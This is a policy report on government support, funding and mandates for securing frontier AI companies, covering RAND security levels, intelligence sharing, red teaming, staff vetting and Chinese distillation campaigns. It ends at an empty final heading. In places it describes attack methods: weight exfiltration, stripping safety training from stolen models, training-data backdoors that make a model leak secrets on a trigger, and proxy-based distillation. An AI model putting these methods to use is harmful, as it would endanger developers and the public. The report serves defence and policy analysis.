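# Government's role in securing frontier AI companies: technical support, funding and compulsion

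## What AI companies must protect, and why they may protect it too little

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop models that match or exceed the most capable ones available at the time. Others would like to steal the finished models, the research methods behind them, and access to the computers that run them. Preventing this is ordinarily the company's own responsibility, as it is for any firm with trade secrets. Governments have taken an interest because a theft could also hurt people with no stake in the company, for instance if a hostile state or a terrorist group obtained a model that helps its user design a weapon.

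A government that wants a company to be better protected can lend it expertise, pay part of the bill, or compel it to act. Which of these works depends on what needs protecting, who is after it, and why a rich company might still protect it poorly. Much of the published work comes from RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation, and in particular from Sella Nevo, who directs its Center on AI, Security, and Technology. He is an author of the field's standard scale of protection, several of its estimates and one of its main funding proposals, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it would be from independent authors.

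### What an attacker would want

The most obvious target for theft is the file containing a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever copies the weights can run the model. RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, explained that they deserve the closest guard because a thief avoids the cost of training, which was reportedly $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief still has to pay to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word). The thief also needs the architecture, the structure that designers fix before training, but might work it out from the weights.

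A company also cannot control how a stolen copy of its model is used. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and they monitor their own servers for abuse, but a thief can remove the training and run the model on other servers. In the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024), a former member of Anthropic's security team, described how his research group had removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars.

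The size of the weights does help the defender. The files run to terabytes, so a company has a fair chance of noticing or blocking a copy on its way out. Most employees who use the weights never need to read the whole file, so a company can make them work through an interface that resists copying.

Algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how behind a model, offer no such advantage. They are held in code, documents and people's heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's companion to the report on weights, measures their value by the computing power they save. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year. Some of the most valuable insights are compact enough to leak through an overheard phone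 call or a conversation at a party. One example is the attention mechanism central to the transformer, the design behind modern language models.

Stolen weights immediately give the thief one working model, while a stolen method lets a thief with chips, data and good engineers build better models for years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model according to people's ratings of its answers. An adversary who had obtained this technique before publication would have gained no model to run, but could have improved every later model of its own. Stolen methods are therefore worth most to well-equipped states and large competitors, while stolen weights are useful to almost anyone who can rent computers. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence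 Research Institute, judged that protecting algorithmic secrets is probably more neglected than protecting weights.

Some attackers may prefer to alter a system rather than copy it. Anyone who gains access to the training systems (the data, code and computers with which a company builds a model) could plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off. In an essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, Nevo described a foreign adversary that plants backdoors in peacetime for use in a war. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a backdoor used for theft, in which the attacker poisons the training data so that the finished model reveals company secrets when triggered. RAND's two reports deal almost entirely with theft, so their scales are a weaker guide to sabotage.

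Outsiders can also take a model's capabilities without breaking in, by training another model on its outputs. American officials warned about this technique, called distillation, in 2026. The copy is usually somewhat worse than the original, but its maker needs neither the original weights nor the know-how behind them.

### Five levels of protection

Each security level on RAND's scale is a set of defences that should stop a given class of attacker, and it includes everything in the levels below it. For the 2024 report, Nevo and his co-authors interviewed about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They listed 38 ways of getting at model weights, from stolen passwords to armed break-ins, and asked the experts how feasible each would be for increasingly well-resourced attackers.

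| Level | Attacker it should stop | Resources behind one operation | One of the required measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor authentication at login |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights sit only on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and disloyal employees | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million | Staff reach the weights only through software that hinders copying |
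| SL4 | Standard operations of leading state services | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware caps the rate at which data can leave the weight store |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Weights not in production use sit on a completely isolated network |

The SL4 measure limits how fast data can leave the storage that holds the weights, so the weights' large size helps the defender. Suppose a model's weights occupy two terabytes and the only connection out of storage carries one megabyte a second. An intruder who has beaten every other defence would still need about 23 days to copy the weights out, and someone might notice in that time. Some of RAND's experts thought such caps extremely useful and only a minor inconvenience, while others thought them ineffective and a serious hindrance to legitimate work.

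A company cannot make itself safe with one large purchase, because the attacks RAND lists call for different defences. A USB cable sold for $180 can give an outsider remote control of the computer it is plugged into. A company with excellent software defences can still lose its weights through a bribed employee or, even if it vets staff well, through a forgotten second copy on a badly configured server. In RAND's interview *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), Nevo said that leading states can spend billions of dollars and combine digital, physical and insider attacks. By the 2024 report's definition, the leading services can mount SL4-type operations more than 100 times a year. They keep SL5-type operations for a handful of targets.

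Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew up a parallel scale for algorithmic insights, with 44 attack routes. It adds routes such as coaxing secrets from researchers, reading screens over their shoulders and approaching former employees, because people can pass on an idea in conversation. The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing the research so that few people know all of it. At the second level, staff informally share sensitive work only with the teams that need it. At the fifth, they need security clearances, cannot work remotely, face limits on travel and may live on site. AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several projects, so compartmentalisation at the top levels hinders their work.

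Both scales rest on expert judgement, and the experts agreed far more about the lower levels than the upper ones. Nearly everyone accepted the lists for SL1 and SL2. On the upper levels, opinions in the 2024 study ranged from the view that SL3 measures would hold off every attacker to the view that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The twenty participants in RAND's May 2025 workshop, on which the report on insights is based, split partly by profession. People from the intelligence world mostly considered shielded rooms and similar physical measures essential against states, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money. A company or government that adopts SL5 as its goal can therefore expect only a plausible defence, which is all that RAND promises in its definition.

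Estimates of how long companies would need to reach these levels are even rougher. 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, an interview from August 2024, discussed seven priority measures that RAND considered feasible within about a year. They include keeping all copies of the weights in one controlled system and hardening staff access to them. The measures cover a good part of SL3 but by no means all of it. SL4 takes longer because companies can no longer rely on software or general-purpose hardware at critical points, and they may have to change how they set up their data centres. RAND stated in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5 and that a company would probably need help from the national security community to do so. Ladish, citing RAND's interim report, said the necessary research could take up to five years, but added that he did not know enough to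 confirm that figure.

Commercial models are hard to protect partly because they have to stay in use. *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains that developing even the option of protecting weights against states could take years, since the models serve large numbers of untrusted users every day. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a task force is working on a technical roadmap. If a government waits until a model is plainly dangerous, funding will not secure the top level of protection within months.

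### What companies say, and what thieves have taken

Several leading companies have published frameworks promising to tighten security as their models grow more capable. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) describes two cases from 2025. Anthropic activated stronger protections in May, having said that it could not rule out that its latest Claude model might help someone develop biological weapons. Google adopted more robust security after finding that a version of its Gemini model was nearing the point at which it could assist damaging cyberattacks. The promises have therefore had some effect, but they remain voluntary, and the companies differ in what they measure, where they set the thresholds for tighter security and which security standards they follow.

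Nevo's essay for IFP is harsher about what the companies promised. He wrote that Google DeepMind planned only SL2, a level meant to stop opportunistic professionals but not crime syndicates or insiders, for models that would substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. He also wrote that OpenAI had not committed to any concrete security measures, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Companies revise these documents often, so either may have promised more since. A company may also do more than it publicly promises, because it fears that publishing the details would help attackers.

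Outsiders' estimates of companies' actual security are informed guesses. In February 2024 Ladish put most companies somewhere between SL2 and SL3. In the interview that August, Nevo said that central, access-controlled storage of weights, which he called basic, was not yet comprehensive across the industry. In the later FAR.AI talk *Security*, Thiergart estimated that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few were perhaps starting on SL4, and that some were well behind. By 2026 RAND reported that many frontier companies use its weight-security standard, but using the standard does not mean a company has reached its higher levels. None of these estimates places the industry at a level designed to stop a determined state.

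The known thefts are few and varied. In 2024, RAND counted one definite and one possible case of a leading model leaking irretrievably. Meta's LLaMA appeared online in March 2023, and in January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that a model with performance close to GPT-4's had leaked. A federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing infrastructure. North Korean operatives have also obtained jobs at American technology companies under false identities, a method RAND lists as "candidate placement".

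Related cases show how little skill some thefts require. In 2022 Lapsus$, a hacking group that Ladish described as not far from a band of teenagers, broke into the chip designer Nvidia and took source code and the usernames and passwords of 71,000 employees. The group got in by deceiving people, not by using secret software flaws. Researchers, including some from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, have also shown that they could recover one layer of OpenAI models' weights just by sending queries through the public interface. Nevo knew of no one who had extracted a whole frontier model that way, and the experts RAND consulted disagreed on whether doing so was trivial or mathematically impossible.

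None of these cases involves a foreign state stealing the weights of a closely held frontier model, but that is only weak evidence that such thefts are rare. Several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-tier state operations they knew about had never become public, and intruders of this class typically stay inside a network for years before anyone finds them. We would therefore expect few public cases even if such thefts were common, as long as they were well executed.

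### Would companies pay for enough security by themselves?

The main argument that companies would protect their models too little is that theft creates an externality, meaning harm that falls on others and that the company therefore doesn't count. A company loses customers, and knows it, if a thief copies its model and sells a cheaper service, but most of the damage falls on others if the thief uses the model to attack hospitals or design a pathogen. Nevo's backdoor case is the purest example, because a flaw that an enemy plants for use in wartime doesn't affect the company's peacetime profits. On this view, a company has sound reasons to stop spending on security before the public would want it to.

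Competition widens the gap because strict security costs money and slows research, so a company that accepts both while its competitors do not may fall behind. Mitch and colleagues note that developers may have a reason to hold back on security if they believe their peers are not investing in it. They cite former employees who described a lax approach to safety and security because the company did not want to slow down. Ladish estimated that SL5 would consume about a third of an AI company's budget, though he said this was a guess. He thought existing incentives might carry companies to SL3, and some of them to SL4, but not further. The argument holds even if the cost of SL5 is much lower than he guessed.

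*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion, drawing on more than twenty leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. Public-private partnerships came sixth among the ten priorities they rated most important, and the paper calls for public investment in security measures that single companies cannot justify commercially. Gekker and two co-authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers and governments and could profit if the advice were taken. The paper discloses this interest, and RAND had independent reviewers check whether it influenced the work.

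A serious counterargument is that AI companies already have strong reasons to protect their weights and methods. These are their most valuable property, and a firm that lets a competitor copy them has wasted its investment. A theft would also embarrass the company before customers and investors. Leading developers have large resources and skilled engineers, and they have published frameworks without being legally required to. Mitch and colleagues, who present both sides, add that government involvement could itself do harm, because strict requirements would burden small companies most and might give an advantage to foreign developers who face no similar rules. The nuclear and electricity industries also had a clearer idea of how a security failure could harm the public, whereas there is little precedent for AI.

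The reply shows that companies will spend a good deal on security, and their steady movement towards SL3 supports this. It doesn't show that they would pay for SL5, which is the disputed point. A company that can afford SL5 may not gain from it, because the losses that justify SL5 fall largely on other people. The strongest part of the reply is the doubt about whether a stolen model would do much harm to others. If the theft would mostly hurt the company that made the model, private and public interests are nearly the same and a government has little to correct.

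### A worked example

A small calculation makes the size of the gap visible. All of its numbers are invented. Let a company spend z million dollars on security, and let the probability of theft be

p(z) = 0.4 · exp(−z/200).

With no spending the risk is 40%. Each further dollar lowers it, but by less than the dollar before. Suppose a theft would cost the company $2 billion, or 2,000 in units of a million. The company wants the smallest sum of spending and expected loss:

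z + 2,000 · 0.4 · exp(−z/200).

The company should stop adding to its security spending when one more dollar reduces its expected loss by exactly one dollar. Setting the derivative to zero gives 4 · exp(−z/200) = 1, so z = 200 · ln 4, or about $277 million. At that level of spending, the risk of theft is still 10%, but accepting it is not a mistake for the company, because reducing the risk further would cost it more than it saved.

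If the total loss to society is $20 billion, including the company's own $2 billion, the same calculation gives 40 · exp(−z/200) = 1. The best spending is then 200 · ln 40, or about $738 million, which reduces the risk to 1%. Spending and expected damage together total about $2.3 billion at the company's preferred level of spending and about $940 million at the higher level. The lower level makes sense for the company, but it raises the combined cost to society by more than $1.3 billion.

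A government could close the gap by requiring the company to spend $738 million on security or by paying 90% of its security costs. With the subsidy, the company would voluntarily choose $738 million of protection, because it would bear a tenth of both the cost and the loss. The mandate raises the company's combined spending and expected loss from about $477 million to $758 million. The subsidy lowers that total to about $94 million, but taxpayers pay $664 million, of which about $250 million replaces money the company would have spent anyway.

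Competition reduces how much a company will spend on security. Suppose the company loses a dollar of business for every dollar it spends on security, because stricter rules slow its researchers and customers move to a faster competitor. Without government help or rules, it then spends about $139 million and accepts a 20% risk. A subsidy is a poor remedy here, because even if the government paid the whole security bill, the company would still lose business and would stop at $277 million. A rule that binds all competitors alike works better, since it leaves customers no laxer company to move to, unless that company is abroad.

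Expertise changes the formula itself. If advice from intelligence agencies made each dollar twice as effective, so that 100 replaced 200 in the exponent, the company would spend about $208 million and the risk would be 5%. The company would be safer and spend less than before, without an order or a grant, though it would still spend less than society would want.

Real policy is harder, mainly because nobody knows the true loss to society, which the example assumes is $20 billion. If it were $4 billion, the right spending would be about $416 million, and a mandate of $738 million would waste roughly $160 million. The formula also assumes that companies spend well. A company ordered to spend may buy whatever satisfies an inspector, and RAND's weakest-link point means that a large budget with one gap in it may protect very little. Some defenses take years to develop regardless of spending, and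 attackers who want something badly enough will raise their own budgets in response. The figures do not measure the spending gap at any actual company, but they do show that the remedy depends on the cause. A subsidy suits a company that ignores other people's losses, a common rule suits one that fears losing ground to rivals, and expert help suits one that does not know how to defend itself.

### Support, funding and compulsion

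Technical support is government expertise given to a company in the form of threat intelligence, test attacks, staff vetting and standards. The company still decides what to do, and the approach assumes that it wants better security but lacks the expertise to achieve it. Companies cannot buy some of this support commercially, because private testers cannot lawfully imitate everything an intelligence service does and cannot see classified reports of what foreign services are planning.

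Funding means that the public pays part of the cost of security. The money may go to a company as a grant or tax credit, or it may fund research and secure buildings that several companies can use. In a public-private partnership, government and companies share the cost, risk and control of a project over the long term.

Compulsion means using a law, order, licence or contract condition to make a company act. An informal request backed by such powers is pressure, though a company may find it hard to tell pressure from compulsion. A compliance regime is a set of security requirements from a government or industry body, together with an organisation that checks and enforces them. Requirements that nobody checks leave a company in much the same position as its own published promises do.

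## Help from security agencies: warnings, test attacks and staff vetting

Security agencies can warn an AI company about foreign spies, attack its systems to test them and check the backgrounds of its staff, but the company can decline all of this help. In the United States, most of it would come from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military and classified networks. On 5 June 2026, President Trump directed the NSA and several departments to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to secure the most advanced American AI. Under this order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the partnerships may include threat intelligence, joint test attacks and help with vetting.

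### Which agency does what

Three other American bodies help with this work: the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Britain has two close counterparts.

| Agency | Parent body | Main job | What it can offer an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA, through its AI Security Center | US Department of War | Signals intelligence; security of military and classified networks | Threat intelligence, test attacks, security guidance |
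| CISA | US Department of Homeland Security | Defence of civilian federal networks; advice to critical infrastructure | Test attacks, alerts about software flaws, practice exercises |
| FBI | US Department of Justice | Investigation of espionage and computer intrusions | Warnings about specific threats; an investigation after a break-in |
| CAISI | US Department of Commerce | Testing of AI models; work on standards | Model evaluations under voluntary agreements |
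| National Cyber Security Centre | GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency | National cyber defence | Warnings, guidance, help after serious attacks |
| AI Security Institute | Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Research on and testing of frontier models | Tests of dangerous abilities and of safeguards |

The NSA's AI Security Center, set up in 2023, is part of a larger unit that already gives defence contractors free threat intelligence and penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in). Horizon, an organisation that places specialists in federal offices, says in its June 2026 guide *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?* that the NSA has one of the government's largest groups of skilled technical cyber staff.

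CAISI and the British AI Security Institute mostly measure what a model can do, not whether someone could steal it. CAISI's parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), could help prevent theft by writing technical standards. Mitch and colleagues compared 126 measures from the middle levels of RAND's scale with five existing sets of security rules. They found no detailed standard for several measures, including monitoring how staff and software interact with the model's weights and practice attempts to smuggle the weights out. NIST usually takes a long time to reach agreement on a standard. It has begun a pilot project to publish early drafts faster, but this could lock in a method before anyone knows which one works best.

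Britain similarly separates model testing from cyber defence. Its AI Security Institute, like CAISI, relies on companies to grant access voluntarily. The National Cyber Security Centre and CISA jointly published guidelines for secure AI development in November 2023, with support from agencies in more than a dozen other countries. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but most other frontier companies are American and would turn first to the US government.

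### From an intelligence report to a company's security team

An intelligence agency that warns a company about an attack may reveal how it found out. If it passes on a foreign service's message word for word, that service can work out which of its channels is being intercepted. The usual solution is a tearline, a passage that keeps the useful facts but leaves out the source, so that people without a security clearance can read it.

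Mitch and colleagues describe how a tearline would be used in an imagined phishing campaign, in which attackers send deceptive messages to the staff of AI companies. An intelligence agency learns of the campaign, writes a tearline and sends it to one lead federal agency, which forwards it to the companies' security teams. The teams search their own systems for indicators of compromise, which are traces such as a suspicious internet address or malicious software. Every company reports back, even if it found nothing. The lead agency combines the reports, removes the companies' names and gives the results to the intelligence agencies. It then sends further details to the companies that found traces.

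Reports from companies that found nothing help the agencies judge how far the campaign has spread. A company also takes a risk when it reports back, because it may be telling the government about a break-in that its customers and investors don't know about.

Agencies can instead give some employees security clearances and show them the full report. These employees learn more, but they have to read it in a specially protected room and cannot discuss it freely with colleagues. A cleared security chief might know that a foreign intelligence service has compromised a certain type of router but be unable to tell the engineers why they should replace it. Google and some other large companies already handle classified material, but newer AI companies may lack the rooms and systems for it.

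A company's use of a warning depends on how detailed it is. Strategic information covers long-term threats, such as whether a foreign state has made frontier models a priority for its spies. Executives need it to decide what level of security to aim for and how much to spend. Operational information describes a particular campaign and its methods, so that security managers know what to strengthen. In October 2024, for example, American agencies published an assessment of Iranian hackers who were breaking into critical infrastructure by guessing passwords on a large scale. Tactical information gives details for immediate use, such as an address to block or the software flaws listed in CISA's public catalogue, which attackers are already exploiting.

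The government probably has its greatest advantage over commercial security firms in strategic information. A good firm can collect suspicious addresses, but it can't see which targets a foreign government has set for its intelligence services.

### What companies told RAND

The best-known complaints about government warnings come from 17 interviews that Mitch and colleagues conducted between January and March 2025 with people from the federal government, the AI industry and the cybersecurity profession. Using RAND's five security levels as a common reference, the researchers asked which protections AI companies found hardest to put in place and what only the government could provide.

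The researchers approached several dozen federal experts just after a new administration had taken office, and some were reluctant to take part while its policy was unclear. Relatively few of the people they interviewed were working at AI companies at the time.

According to the resulting report, the information agencies share is sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on, and companies deal with so many agencies that they get confused. One interviewee added that the government sends too much tactical detail, which companies can often get themselves, and too few of the assessments executives need. These complaints are plausible, but the evidence is thin. The report cites one industry interview and a 2015 congressional research paper for the first two complaints. It cites an industry interview held on the same day, quite possibly the same interview, for the third.

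Older evidence supports this. In a 2019 survey of computer staff at organisations that used threat intelligence, at most 18% named a government sharing programme as their main source. Mitch and colleagues note that the federal government has set up many sharing forums that industry hardly used, and warn that extra reports can make it easier to miss the one that matters.

They recommended that a single agency deal with AI companies. CAISI was one candidate, though they thought CISA or the NSA might suit intelligence work better. The June 2026 memorandum follows this advice only in part. It makes the NSA's AI Security Center the channel for the partnerships but makes the Secretary of War, the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's director jointly responsible for them. It requires agencies to coordinate their dealings with companies only "when practicable".

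The researchers also wanted threats to AI companies to rank higher among the priorities that guide American intelligence collection. In the memorandum, the president told the Director of National Intelligence to give priority to foreign AI that threatens the United States. This is a different subject, since a spy who studies a Chinese laboratory's newest model may learn nothing about who is trying to break into an American laboratory. A classified annex may contain more about threats to the companies.

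### Sharing among companies, and the law that protects it

Companies can also warn each other, and may be more willing to do that than to tell the government. Many American industries have an information sharing and analysis centre, a membership body through which firms exchange warnings. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed one for AI. By then, members of the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit founded by leading AI companies, had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats.

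There is little public sign that the government's AI information-sharing centre became an important channel. Horizon described CISA's AI work in some detail in June 2026 and mentioned an older programme for cooperation with industry, but no such centre. Three months later, the NSA, CISA and the FBI were still advising AI companies to "establish cross-organization intelligence sharing", and their main recommendations did not mention a centre either.

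The law on sharing has been unstable too. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from certain lawsuits when they share signs of an attack, and it limits how regulators can use the information. Mitch and colleagues urged Congress to update the act before it expired in September 2025 and to make clear that it covers AI companies and the weaknesses specific to AI systems. Congress instead let it lapse at the end of that month, then revived it in November for about eleven weeks. A company can hardly rely on such short-lived protection when building a sharing system meant to last for years.

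Under the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2025, the NSA's AI Security Center would write a playbook for defending advanced AI against theft by foreign states. President Trump's memorandum a year later gave the centre a broader assignment. But a memorandum is easier to undo than a law, and Trump's memorandum rescinded one that President Biden had issued on the same subject in 2024.

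### The September 2026 warning about distillation

The fullest public example of a government warning to AI companies concerns distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. In early 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic said that China-based firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had distilled their models on a wide scale, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In April Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science and technology office, made the same accusation in a memo. He promised to share information with American companies, help them coordinate and work with them on best practices, according to the magazine Security Management. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that the plan would worry China's AI laboratories.

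NSA, CISA and the FBI gave their own account in September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They judged that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. In their summary, the agencies did not accuse the Chinese government of ordering the campaigns.

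In the method they describe, a Chinese developer gets around American companies' restrictions on access from China by using "transfer stations", a grey market of intermediaries that forward its requests and hide their origin. It may also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share each one among a team of programmers. Its software then sends the American model large numbers of questions and stores the answers, along with the model's written reasoning where it can get it. If the American company blocks one route, the software switches to another. It also checks the quality of the answers, in case the company has begun to tamper with them. Finally, the developer trains its own model on what it has collected.

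The NSA, CISA and FBI recommended that AI companies look for suspicious patterns, such as new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. They also recommended that companies subtly alter their answers to customers they suspect of copying, so that the copied material is less useful, and exchange information with other AI companies, cloud providers and resellers.

Outside help is most useful for the last of these. Suppose a developer spreads a million requests evenly over 50 accounts at each of five providers. Each account sends only 4,000 requests, which may look like ordinary heavy use, and each provider sees only a fifth of the campaign. Altering the answers is a weaker defence, because the agencies say the Chinese companies already test for it, and a provider that wrongly suspects a customer will give that customer worse service.

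Some of the dates in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek had distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, and DeepSeek had already released R1 that January. DeepSeek revised V3 later in the year, which may explain part of the mismatch, but the stated period still ends before either American model came out. The central accusation doesn't depend on these dates, and two of the affected companies had made it themselves. We would still be cautious about relying on any single item on the list.

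The American companies already knew part of what was in the warning, because they had publicly accused at least three of the six firms months before. The agencies added more names, a judgement about the Chinese government and an overview of several providers. It is hard to tell whether the agencies' warning changed anything. They reported that Moonshot AI had extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released only in June 2026, so the White House's warning in April had not stopped such extraction.

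### Test attacks

A red team attacks a company, with its permission, to test whether it would notice an intruder, which the company can't learn from warnings alone. Microsoft and Google have their own red teams, and Anthropic and OpenAI appear to hire outsiders occasionally to test their networks.

Government red teams can draw on classified reports about how foreign services work. Mitch and colleagues cite the US military's Cyber Assessment Program, which uses such reports in its test attacks. Suppose the reports show that a foreign service enters through a certain make of router, then moves around using only the administrative software already on the network, which leaves few traces. The red team can imitate this and see whether anyone raises the alarm. A commercial tester knows only the methods that have become public, and the foreign service may have stopped using those. The company can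 fix the weakness without learning where the government got the idea.

Government teams can also take more time. CISA's red team spent eight months on a single civilian federal agency, including nearly 200 days of testing, according to an account CISA published in July 2024. The team gained initial access, compromised the network and identified possible routes from there into other systems. Commercial tests typically last two or three months, judging by the websites of several providers that Mitch and colleagues reviewed. The extra time matters because the best foreign services are patient, and a company may not stay as alert over most of a year as it does for a few weeks.

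CISA tested a government office, so the result is a poor guide to how well a frontier AI company would do. The test also lasted eight months, while RAND assumes that a top-priority state operation would involve a thousand people working for several years. A company that withstood a test like CISA's would have good evidence that it could resist lesser attacks, but only slight evidence that it could resist the worst ones.

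Findings from security assessments can also help companies that were not assessed. In October 2023 the NSA and CISA published a list of common configuration mistakes in large organisations' networks, based on many of their assessments. With the companies' consent, the agencies could publish a similar list for systems that hold model weights.

Companies have reason to hesitate before letting a government team in. The testers may see trade secrets or customers' data, disrupt the business, or produce a list of weaknesses that attracts regulators' attention. Mitch and colleagues suggest that the two sides first agree on what the team may touch and who may read the results. They could also begin with a purple-team exercise, in which the attackers work openly alongside the company's defenders and show them each step. The defenders learn a lot from this, but it doesn't test whether they would have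 caught the attack unprompted.

### Staff vetting

None of these tests would expose an employee who is already working for a foreign intelligence service. An ordinary commercial background check covers identity, education, past jobs and criminal record. It is good at catching people who lie carelessly about their past, but it would probably miss someone with a clean record whose family is being threatened by a foreign government.

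A clearance investigation looks for that sort of vulnerability. Applicants for an American security clearance list their foreign relatives and contacts, their travel and their debts, and investigators may interview people who know them. Investigators can also search government records that are closed to private employers, including records about foreign intelligence services. After granting the clearance, the government keeps checking criminal, financial and terrorism databases.

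The government could help vet AI company staff in several ways. It could grant full clearances to researchers in sensitive positions even if they do no government work, but only American citizens would qualify. It could instead carry out parts of the investigation, such as the search for links to foreign intelligence, and leave the decision about the job to the company. According to Mitch and colleagues, this might allow checks on foreign nationals too, but it would need new legal authority. The lightest option is a database check, in which the company submits a name and learns only whether the person passed. American ports already screen workers this way, and a similar programme for chemical plants identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism.

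Vetting rules are hardest to set for foreign researchers. American AI companies depend heavily on scientists born abroad, so restricting the most sensitive projects to citizens would exclude some of the best people and might send them to a competitor overseas. But admitting everyone after a brief check would miss the employees whom foreign governments can most easily pressure, for instance through relatives at home.

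Clearances are also slow. The agency that handles them had a large backlog in 2025, and although the backlog had shrunk by 24% by May, thousands of AI employees would add to it. Employers face legal limits too. In California, where many of the companies are based, they may not ask about criminal history on a first application. Vetting files are also sensitive, because a foreign intelligence service could use a record of someone's debts, relatives and past mistakes for blackmail.

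Mistaken accusations may be a bigger problem than they seem. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees in sensitive positions, two of whom are foreign agents, and the check catches an agent half the time and wrongly flags one innocent person in a hundred. It will flag about 20 innocent people and one agent, and miss the other agent. These numbers are invented, but whenever spies are rare, a check like this will flag mostly innocent people. The company would need to treat a flag as a reason to investigate, and someone has to pay for the investigation and protect the employee's reputation while it lasts.

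Vetting also does little to prevent carelessness, or to catch an employee who has no foreign ties and just wants money. It works best alongside the technical limits on access to weights that RAND recommends, which restrain dishonest employees even if no one has identified them.

### What the NSA says it is doing

The June 2026 memorandum gave the agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to develop their partnerships. The next substantial public statement came on 8 December, when the NSA said that foreign intelligence services were "actively targeting" AI companies' "models, research, and people" and that it was collaborating with the companies against the threat (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). The agency added that the collaboration would let American companies develop their technology securely and "at full speed".

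In its statement, the NSA also appeared to be responding to reports that it was considering sweeping restrictions on cryptography research and that AI companies had paused such work under pressure from it, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). DiMolfetta's *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (2026) noted that the agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause. The statement is therefore partly a defence of the NSA's conduct. In the published quotations, the agency did not name any company or describe any test attack, shared report or vetted employee.

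Little is publicly known about what the NSA has done for AI companies. The public record consists mainly of general guidance on deploying AI systems securely, from April 2024, and the distillation advisory. The companies may well be receiving classified warnings, but secrecy would make it impossible to tell from the public record how active such a programme is. The public evidence for test attacks on frontier AI companies and government vetting of their staff is a memorandum's list of what partnerships "may include". The list also mentions data centre protection and joint research that companies cannot do alone.

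### Staff and money

The presidential memorandum makes all its tasks "subject to the availability of appropriations", which means that agencies have to pay for them out of the money Congress gives them. It also gives companies no legal right to the help, so a company that the agencies turn away cannot appeal.

CISA shows the clearest signs of strain. Horizon reported that by June 2026 the agency had lost about a third of its staff over the previous year and was on its third acting director. Horizon had an interest in the subject because it was advertising a fellowship to fill government vacancies, but others have described similar problems. Mitch and colleagues found that government red teams had long struggled to hire and keep people, that demand from the military was high and that cuts in early 2025 had further reduced CISA's team. In November 2026 President Trump nominated Michael LoSapio,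 the security chief of the software company Palantir, to lead the agency.

CAISI has been small from the start. Congress allowed up to $10 million for it in the 2024 budget year, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. The year before, the British government had given an initial £100 million to the taskforce that became its own institute. CAISI's place in American policy has become uncertain. Horizon pointed out that the June memorandum does not mention the Commerce Department, while OpenAI and others in the industry were lobbying to preserve CAISI's role in testing models.

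These shortages matter more for some types of help than for others. There are few frontier AI companies, so few test attacks would be needed. Testing six companies a year for eight months each would take 48 team-months, or four red teams working all year. A government that considered this important could probably find four teams, though it would have to take them away from military work. Tearlines take even less work once the intelligence exists. Vetting takes the most, because each employee adds work that continues for as long as they have the job.

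The memorandum tells agencies to use special pay rules to attract AI specialists and orders the creation of a reserve of outside experts whom the government can call on. These people would also be useful to AI companies, which can usually pay them far more.

### Can a company trust a helper that also spies?

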